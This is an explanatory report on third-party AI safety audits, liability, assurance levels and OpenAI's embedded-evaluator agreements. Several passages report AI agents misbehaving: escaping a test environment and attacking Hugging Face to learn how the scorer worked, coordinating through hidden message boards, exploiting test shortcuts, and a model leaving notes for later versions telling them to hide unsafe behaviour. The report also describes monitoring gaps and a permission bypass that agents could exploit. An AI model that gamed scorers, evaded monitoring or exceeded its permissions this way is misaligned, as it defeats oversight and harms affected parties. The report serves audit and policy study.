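# Why AI developers buy third-party safety audits, and how liability and regulation change the decision

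## Audits, providers, deployers and liability: the basic ideas

In a third-party safety audit, an outside body examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model and the company that develops it, using information that the public cannot see. Some developers pay for such audits, or let auditors in at their own expense, even though audits take money and staff time and may uncover things the company would rather not have on record. Whether a developer gains from an audit depends a good deal on who has to pay when its model causes harm, and this depends as much on the law as on engineering.

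Suppose a company sells ten competing travel agencies access to a general-purpose language model, and each agency builds a customer-service chatbot on it. Because of a fault, the model sometimes gives confident but wrong legal advice when a customer asks about canceling a booking. One agency's chatbot tells many customers that they can cancel for a refund. They cancel, get nothing back, and lose $2 million in total. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses rival travel agencies with this kind of chatbot to illustrate an economic model of the AI supply chain; the ten agencies and the sums of money here are hypothetical.

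The customers, the agency or the model's developer must bear the $2 million loss. It is less obvious who would have paid to find the fault beforehand. Suppose that the agencies have to cover such losses, and that each has a 5 percent chance per year of an accident this large, for an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Suppose also that an outside audit of the model costs $300,000, is certain to find the fault, and lets the developer fix it for almost nothing, though no real audit can guarantee this. No single agency will spend $300,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100,000. But the ten agencies together face an expected loss of $1 million a year, so a single audit that protects them all is well worth buying. The developer is the natural buyer because it controls the model and can fix it for all ten customers at once. But as long as the agencies bear the losses, the developer gains from the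 audit only the extra amount they will pay for a safer model.

### Provider and deployer

The company that develops the model and sells access to it is the provider. Each travel agency is a deployer, or downstream firm, meaning a business that builds a product or service on the provider's model.

The European Union's AI Act gives "provider" and "deployer" legal meanings, which the European Commission's *Article 3* sets out. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or commissions one, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act also defines a "downstream provider" as a business whose AI system integrates a model, whether its own or somebody else's. A travel agency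 that puts a chatbot into service under its own name would therefore seem to be both a downstream provider and a deployer. The two roles carry different legal duties, but the difference matters much less for the question of who pays for safety, so this report uses "deployer" for both.

### From an internal test to a certificate

People use the words "test," "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, and newspapers often use "auditor" for any outsider who tests an AI model. The three activities differ in who does them and in how strong a claim their results can support.

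An internal test is one that the provider's own staff run. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, internal teams usually test first whether a new model crosses a danger threshold, such as giving substantial help with the development of biological weapons, and then whether the safeguards work. These teams know the system better than any outsider, but they work for a company that wants to release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to the pressure on them to narrow their scope or sign off early.

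An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and outsiders can run one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test or measurement, from an assessment, which is a broader judgment that may also draw on documents and interviews. The meaning of an outside evaluation's result depends heavily on how carefully someone checked it. In one of the playbook's examples, METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and first estimated that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

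Verification starts from a claim the provider has already made. Brundage and colleagues define it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as how much computing power went into training. The Frontier Model Forum gives a more worrying example, in which a developer reports that its model falls just short of a danger threshold for doing AI research on its own, and an outsider repeats those tests to see whether the result holds. Because the provider chooses the claim, a verifier can fully confirm it and still miss a danger the provider never mentioned. For example, a verifier could confirm the claim "our model refuses to help with fraud" without finding the cancellation fault at the ten travel agencies.

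An audit against a standard is wider. A qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance (justified confidence) that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. In a financial audit, for example, an accountant checks a company's published figures and the internal controls that produced them. For an AI provider, the standard may be a law, good industry practice or the provider's own published safety policy. Brundage and colleagues write that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist in December 2025. The nearest thing they found was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They place that review on the lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels," a scale of how much confidence an audit can give.

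A third-party audit differs from other assessments because the examiner comes from outside the provider and sees non-public information. An audit can include an evaluation or a verification exercise. A researcher who tests a chatbot through its public website does useful work, but this isn't an audit because the researcher sees only what is public.

Certification adds a formal statement, often a mark on the product, that the product meets stated requirements. Underwriters Laboratories has long tested and certified consumer goods, and manufacturers pay for its certificate when buyers avoid goods without one. Under the AI Act, independent bodies can test, inspect and certify high-risk AI systems. But the provider itself uses the CE mark to indicate that its system conforms, so the mark alone does not prove that anyone outside the company has examined the system.

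Until recently, AI developers only occasionally had outsiders test their models before a release. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three private groups as testers of early versions of its o3 model in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. At the end of that year, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary user, contracts were confidential, and results were one-off. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The heads of leading developers promised independent evaluation, and California enacted laws on auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. People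 then disagreed over who should do the evaluations. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with AI risk, while Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the science. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) immediately objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve the evaluators' team members and choose which employees they spoke to.

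### Liability and minimum standards

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Its most common form is negligence. The customers who lost $2 million would have to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. If the agency had tested its chatbot as thoroughly as a sensible business would, it would owe them nothing in negligence. But nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care with an advanced AI model, so a court may later find a deployer negligent for a choice that is defensible today, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

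Under strict liability, it doesn't matter how careful the defendant was. The customers need to show only that the product caused the loss or, in much of product liability law, that a defect in it did. A careful agency then pays the same $2 million as a careless one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that such no-fault rules have a practical advantage because they leave firms less room to argue their way out of paying.

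A statutory penalty is a sum that a legislature sets for each breach of a law, regardless of how much anyone lost. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 per violation. A thousand violations would cost $2.5 million, so the court dispute may center on what counts as one violation. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. These claims are allegations, and OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

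A minimum standard is a legal duty to reach a set level of safety, and it applies before any harm has happened. For example, a law might require a travel chatbot to answer 99 of every 100 questions about refunds correctly. A regulator could then act against a chatbot that answers only 97 correctly, even if no traveler has lost money. Liability applies only after harm, because it requires an injured person, a loss and some evidence connecting the loss to the defendant. It still influences firms in advance, since a company that expects to pay $2 million for an accident will spend something now to make the accident less likely. This influence is weaker when the company doubts it will have to pay.

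That expectation may be weak with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. The bad cancellation advice might come from the provider's training of the model, the agency's further training on its own data, or an outdated refund policy that someone at the agency pasted into the instructions, none of which the customer can see. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes that the law of civil wrongs, which acts after harm has occurred, cannot prevent all harms and needs regulation alongside it.

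Relying on standards alone faces an equally serious objection. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated rules made in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a system. For example, a standard that covers only refund questions does nothing about bad advice on visas. Someone still has to decide, after the harm, who compensates whom. This argument seems right, and it is a reason to expect most legal systems to end up using both standards and liability.

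### Upstream and downstream rules

Lawmakers also have to decide whether to place liability or a minimum standard on deployers (a downstream rule) or on the provider (an upstream rule). The options in the travel case are as follows.

| | Downstream rule: binds the ten agencies | Upstream rule: binds the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The agency whose chatbot gave the bad advice repays the $2 million | The provider repays the $2 million |
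| Minimum standard | Each agency must bring its chatbot up to the required score before customers use it | The provider must bring the model up to the required score before selling access |

A legislature may combine several of these options. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents an economic model in which a regulator can set a minimum safety level for the provider, the deployer, both or neither. The paper cautions that deployers may be free to put the technology to dangerous uses if only providers have duties, and that if only deployers have duties, the burden falls on smaller firms and may miss the companies with the most influence over the technology. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) emphasizes the second concern, warning that too many compulsory risk assessments by deployers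 would spread compliance costs to firms throughout the economy.

If each of the ten agencies in the example had to commission its own $300,000 examination of the model, together they would spend $3 million to find the same fault ten times. But even the most thorough examination of the provider's model would not reveal that one agency's refund policy was out of date.

The party a law holds liable does not necessarily bear the final cost, because providers and deployers bargain over price. A deployer that expects to pay for an AI model's mistakes will offer the provider less for the model. In Tsoy's economic model, a provider with no liability can therefore still gain from making its AI model safer.

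### The two jobs of an audit

A provider may want an audit to find faults that its engineers can fix, or to prove to a customer, insurer, regulator or court that it has taken care. OpenAI gave both reasons in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), where it wrote of protecting against blind spots and fostering trust. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction between better safety and more confident investment and deployment, and they warn that the two goals sometimes call for different kinds of audit.

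Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have already found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release. A private memo to the engineers is enough when the purpose is to find and fix faults. In the travel case, finding and fixing the cancellation fault removes $1 million a year of expected loss, regardless of who would have borne it.

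An audit can also provide proof of care, even when it leaves the expected loss unchanged because the model was already sound or the auditor missed the fault. That proof may affect which provider the agencies choose, what an insurer charges and how a court sees the provider's conduct. A private memo is of little use for this, because the people the provider wants to convince need a report they can read and an auditor they have reason to believe.

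The form of liability affects which benefits of an audit are worth paying for. Under negligence, an audit can help a provider both by reducing accidents and by providing evidence of reasonable care when one happens anyway. Under strict liability, evidence of care is no defense, so an audit lowers the provider's liability costs only if it leads to fewer or smaller accidents.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements include both work meant to help the developer and work meant to inform outsiders. Goodfire will analyze models during training to help debug them. It will also publish its findings, but its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, according to the terms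 quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire can help OpenAI's engineers even if outsiders don't trust its results, but Apollo's reports are worth much less to outsiders who suspect that OpenAI steered them. The complaint in Mother Jones about OpenAI's say over people and interviews therefore matters most for work meant to inform outsiders.

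## What an audit can and cannot assure

Suppose an auditor examines the model behind the ten travel agencies and reports, "We found no case in which the model gave wrong advice about refunds." Before relying on this, an agency would want to know whether the auditor tried 200 conversations or 3,000, whether it tested the model that customers now use or an earlier version, and whether the provider had the right to remove a paragraph before publication.

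The chance of finding a fault depends heavily on how many conversations the auditor tries. If the fault appears in 1 of every 1,000 conversations about refunds, an auditor who tries 200 has an 82 percent chance of missing it, while one who tries 3,000 has a 5 percent chance. More time and computing power can therefore justify more confidence, but only in the claim that the auditor tested, since conversations about refunds provide no evidence about how the system handles visas.

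An audit report that identifies a fault is much easier to rely on than one that finds none. A single wrong answer disproves the claim that the model never gives wrong advice, whether the auditor found it in two days or two months. Limits on the auditor's access and time therefore weaken a finding of no faults far more than a finding of a fault.

### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The claims an auditor can make depend on what the provider asked them to do. The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by function into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

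In a confirmation exercise, the outsider checks the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, review its methods, or follow its whole argument from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. Someone reviewing the methods might ask whether a test on dangerous pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only a general knowledge of microbiology. Each approach leaves something unchecked. A rerun requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the results will still vary somewhat because a model doesn't always answer the same question the same way. Someone who reviews the methods without running the tests can't catch a programming error in them.

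An audit that verifies a developer's claims lets the developer choose the questions. In November 2025, OpenAI described outside assessments as evaluations that confirm its safety claims or add evidence to them, which makes the company's claims the starting point.

In a robustness exercise, outside testers choose their own methods and may try to get past the model's safeguards as an attacker would. This gives a skeptical reader better evidence, because a safety claim tested only by the developer may depend on how the developer designed the tests. But if the outside testers fail to break a safeguard, they have shown only that one team could not break it with the time and access it had.

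Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or extra staff, for example in a highly specialized or classified field where its own employees lack data. The Forum describes this work more as designing special tests or adding capacity during busy periods than as judging safety claims. It can be very useful to the engineers, but it gives a customer or insurer little reason for confidence because nobody has checked a claim on their behalf.

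A company can announce any of the three exercises as testing by outside experts, so a reader has to find out which one took place. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, and that a model near or past a threshold may also need robustness testing. This seems sensible, but the developer's internal teams usually decide how close the model is to the threshold. If they judged it to be further away than it is, the company would order too light a check.

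### The four AI Assurance Levels

The Forum's functions cover claims about a model and its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because they think a reader can easily take a good result for one part as evidence that the whole is sound. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a model refuses to help with hacking, while the provider keeps the model on a poorly protected server from which a thief could copy it and remove its refusals. The audits they propose would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

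The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rate the audit, not the company's safety. An audit at a high level could find serious safety problems, and an insurer might learn more from it than from a favorable audit at a low level.

AAL-1 is the best that current practice offers, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, which they define as models no more than a year behind the most advanced. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. This is enough to catch honest mistakes, such as a wrongly scored test or a safeguard that fails on the model under examination, but probably not a company that sets out to mislead, because the auditor has little way to tell whether the company left out any records.

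The paper sets AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. At this level, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust, and looks at risks across the company. The access the paper lists includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. With several of these, an auditor can check one source against another. If a company claims that it delays releases when its safety team objects, the auditor can read the minutes of the release meetings and ask the safety team. To sustain a false claim, the company would need its records to match what its employees say. It could still mislead by omission if it chose every document the auditor read and every employee the auditor interviewed.

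At AAL-3, the auditor would take even less for granted and assess the full range of the company's systems, processes and risks. This would make it harder for the company to conceal an entire activity, such as employees' use of a model it never mentioned to the auditor. No developer can buy such an audit today. Brundage and colleagues consider neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 technically and organizationally feasible yet, and recommend only that the leading companies run trials, first of AAL-3 and later of AAL-4.

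AAL-4 would allow the auditor to rule out any materially significant deception by the company. This standard is extremely demanding because the auditor has to show that something does not exist. To exclude a secret training run, for instance, they would presumably have to account for all of the company's computing power, not just inspect the runs it disclosed. AAL-4 would be most valuable to readers who suspect the company is lying, such as a rival or a foreign government.

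More time helps at every level, but it can't make up for poor access. An auditor who spends four months with documents that the company selected may be less able to detect deception than one who spends four weeks choosing their own. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the audit, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the rest. If a provider retrained its model in April, for example, a travel agency that relied on a March audit would be relying on an examination of a different product.

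### What a test of the finished model misses

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI. That timing makes sense for risks that come from customers. But much of the risk depends on how developers use and control their models internally, and internal use can cause harm before any customer has access.

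In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment inside the company, so even a perfect audit of the model that OpenAI eventually sold would have come too late to prevent it. ITPro reports that California's attorney general alleges the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control." If even a small part of that allegation is true, internal use deserves as much attention from auditors as the finished product.

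Training can also leave problems that are hard to see in the finished model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had started writing notes during training that told later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe behavior from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An auditor who sees only the released model might find its answers correct and polite. The auditor would need the training records, and probably some checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), to learn that the notes existed.

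Checkpoints also help auditors study reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well with a grader. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favor the grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training continues. A model with this problem could then score well on a final test that uses a similar grader. By comparing checkpoints, an auditor can see whether the tendency grew during training and roughly when.

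A model may also detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research reports that its work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. The auditor who tried 3,000 refund conversations had a 5 percent chance of missing the fault. If the model detects nine out of ten test conversations and never shows the fault in those, the fault appears in 1 of every 10,000 test conversations, though ordinary customers still meet it in 1 of every 1,000. The auditor's chance of missing it then rises to 74 percent.

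The auditor can't tell this from the results, because a clean result looks the same in both cases. Running ten times as many conversations could restore the original odds, but if the model recognized every test, no number would be enough. Records of what the model did in ordinary use are more helpful, since nobody set those situations up as a test. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is also more helpful, because the model may mention there that it suspects a test. But this reasoning may not reveal everything that influences the model's behavior, and Apollo Research intends to examine whether reasoning relevant to such misconduct would be detectable at all.

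GovAI concludes that developers should host embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. It recommends that these cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions for those agents, and the alignment of models, meaning whether they do what their developers intend. It also wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter. A one-time review would at best describe the company during the weeks the evaluators were there.

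### The embedded-evaluator agreements

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged the same on September 12, according to thezvi. In October, METR said evaluators would ideally be able to use code and infrastructure, including training code and the company's simulation tools, much as an employee studying the same question would, according to Mother Jones. People judged the agreements that followed against these promises.

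OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four assessors has its own subject and set of materials.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
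| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's behavior in training and testing, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating on the training score | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
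| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, which it analyzes with its own software |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, but it will not examine the company's other runs in this first phase. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of the company's monitoring system, thezvi reports.

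Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert controls, whether demanding tests can provoke this behavior, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavorable, according to UA.News.

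The Transluce pilot is shorter, at six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce, a nonprofit, can request more access during the pilot and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. This disclosure is valuable because if OpenAI refuses to share, say, the records of a particular evaluation, readers will at least know where the assessment stopped.

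#### Staff and interviews

Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is hard to avoid. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, Reuters reported in October that AI companies worry evaluators who work on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. But a company that can reject evaluators to protect its secrets could also reject them for being too critical, and outsiders might find it hard to tell which reason applied.

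The limits on interviews are a more serious obstacle to detecting concealment. OpenAI selects the employees to whom Apollo Research may speak, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an engineer wanted to tell Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning, OpenAI would learn of the approach before Apollo heard the details. The rule is likely to discourage the conversations from which an auditor would learn most.

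Apollo also can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The restriction is defensible because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story. But when an employee's statement counts against OpenAI, OpenAI would be the one deciding whether to attest to it.

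#### Redaction and publication

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI will receive the text before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to that committee.

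The committee therefore gets more assurance than a customer does from the same six weeks of work. If the public report mentions no problem with an internal-only model, the customer should conclude nothing from the omission, because Transluce would have had to leave out any such problem.

A hypothetical case shows how the right to disclose redactions affects the reliability of clean reports. Suppose auditors examine 100 models, 50 of which have a serious fault, and find the fault in 40 of those 50. If they can publish everything, 60 models receive a clean report, and 50 of the 60 (83 percent) are sound. If providers remove half of the 40 bad findings and the auditors are not allowed to say so, readers see 80 clean reports, of which only 50 (about 63 percent) belong to sound models. But if the auditors can say that a redaction affected their conclusions, readers can set those 20 reports aside,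 and the remaining 60 are as reliable as they would be without redactions.

This helps explain why Apollo Research calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. The right keeps readers from mistaking a censored report for a clean one, even though it doesn't give them the missing evidence.

#### Whether the access is "employee-like"

Critics of the agreements have mostly compared them with Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of them seemed free to speak to employees. She also pointed out that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

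OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, wrote that the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. According to UA.News, Apollo Research called its pilot an ambitious first step toward broader rights. thezvi welcomed the voluntary agreements but judged that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

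The critics are right about the promise itself. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to employee-level access, and it has no obvious reason to understate what it negotiated. Whether the assessments are still worth reading depends on the claim. Transluce can learn a good deal about how well OpenAI's evaluations capture deception from the evaluations and transcripts, without reading anyone's messages. Limited access is a bigger problem for Apollo's question about internal use. If an incident never entered the monitoring records, assessors relying on those records would probably miss it, even though an employee who noticed something odd might well have mentioned it to a colleague on Slack.

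The agreements only partly match AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. Access to training records, unreleased models and staff interviews resembles what they expect at that level. But AAL-2 also requires a broad view of the company's risks, and each of the four assessors is examining only a part that it agreed on with OpenAI. Their reports could support fairly strong conclusions about those parts, but even together they would not support the conclusion that OpenAI as a whole manages its risks well.

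### How to read a published finding

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had already tried a form of embedded evaluation at OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, separately from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, always with an escort and on devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary became public on October 22. The Straits Times reported the summary's main points.

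The most striking finding is that agents could have used a flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A reader can rely on this heavily because it is unfavorable to OpenAI and comes from evaluators who had read the code. A customer can conclude that OpenAI's monitoring had a serious gap in July, but can't tell whether any agent escaped monitoring, because the evaluators reported only that agents could have used the flaw.

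The evaluators also found a potential way for agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. This concerns customers more directly. Suppose a programmer at one of the travel agencies used Codex from an account that could also open the customer database, and the agency had assumed the restrictions would keep the agent out of it. Even without knowing whether any agent misbehaved elsewhere, the agency now has a good reason to check its logs for that period and reduce the programmer's permissions.

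OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. An insurer deciding what to charge OpenAI, or a business that relies on Codex, should therefore treat the repair as OpenAI's claim rather than an audit finding. The claim covers only vulnerabilities that affect production safeguards, so the evaluators may have found others, which may or may not have been fixed. The insurer could ask for a retest, or for the 61-page report, before it offers a lower price.

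The finding also covers only the monitoring system as it stood on and before July 21. OpenAI was already expanding the system while the evaluators worked, and the summary appeared three months after that date. OpenAI may since have made the system much better by fixing the known flaws, or the parts it added may have new flaws. An insurer cannot tell from the summary which is true.

When the summary of the July exercise omits a subject, readers can't tell whether the evaluators found nothing, didn't look, or wrote something that OpenAI removed. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected greater transparency in the future, and the November terms for Apollo and Transluce provide some of it.

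A court would use the same summary differently, because it would be asking about a particular past harm. Suppose an OpenAI agent damaged a company's computers in early July and the monitoring system recorded nothing. The summary would support the company's claim that the system had a gap at the time. The company would still have to show that the system missed the agent because of this gap and, in a negligence case, that a reasonably careful developer would have closed it sooner. If the damage occurred in December, OpenAI could hardly deny that it knew of the flaw, since it had received the full report. But the company would first have to prove that the flaw was still there, which would require evidence more recent than anything the evaluators saw.

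## What an audit costs the developer

OpenAI paid METR no fee for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but the investigation used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits and the time of at least nine OpenAI researchers. It also led to a 91-page public report on how the company's agents had misbehaved. A developer that budgets only for the auditor's fee can therefore miss most of the cost. It also has to account for computing power, its employees' time, any delay to a release, the risk to its trade secrets, and the damage if a bad finding becomes known.

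### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes both what the agents did and how the investigators found out. Few outside examinations of an AI company have recorded the resources they used in such detail.

The trouble began on July 8, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a collection of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with an impossible one started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn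 how the automatic scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, which OpenAI had never set it up to do.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them on contract. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions and began what they expected to be two days in its offices. They spent six days there over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, using a simpler search for any agent that had touched the message board. Other audits could easily overrun too, since neither side knows at the start which records will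 matter.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because three people could not have read the final set of about 1,300 transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Even at one million tokens each, they would total roughly a billion words, or more than 30 years of full-time reading for one person. The $400,000 in credits paid for the agents' reading, at a little over $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised the team's limit on using the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

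The agents read quickly but unreliably. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the team to check thoroughly. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents were also "very credulous" about the reasoning they read, Wijk said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The team noticed no lies by GPT-5.6 Sol but was not confident that it would have caught one. One investigator half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation," according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). In TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), Sean O hEigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge called the human time available completely inadequate.

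The $400,000 is therefore a low estimate of what a thorough investigation would cost. This investigation was also narrow. OpenAI set the dates, and nearly all the transcripts came from the week of July 7 to 13, although Wijk and colleagues note that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. The team did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. But $400,000 may overstate what OpenAI gave up. The price of credits presumably includes a profit margin, so supplying them probably cost the company less, unless it was so short of computing power that it had to turn away paying customers.

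### Fees and labor

METR charged no fee because it is funded by donations. Its policy is to accept free credits but no payment from the companies it assesses, so its donors paid for the labor. Other evaluators may need to charge, but nobody has settled how. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said evaluators still need a viable business model.

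Audits have no going rate, so the best guide to a fee is the labor involved. The table below assumes that a skilled evaluator costs $20,000 to $40,000 a month, including overheads. The figures in the last two columns are calculated from that assumption, not taken from published prices, and they exclude computing, management and work outside the stated period.

| Examination | People and time | Labor | Estimated labor cost |
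|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring systems, published March 2026 | One person for three weeks | 3 person-weeks | $14,000 to $28,000 |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring system, published October 2026 | Two people for three weeks | 6 person-weeks | $28,000 to $55,000 |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Six people for four months | 24 person-months | $480,000 to $960,000 |

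The US Chamber of Commerce's technology center gave a similar figure for audits of AI systems in general, "hundreds of thousands of dollars," in a comment cited in *Required Evaluations* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, replied that such costs are modest compared with the cost of developing the system. Both claims can be true, since a $500,000 audit would add 25% to the cost of a $2 million system but only 0.025% to the cost of a $2 billion one.

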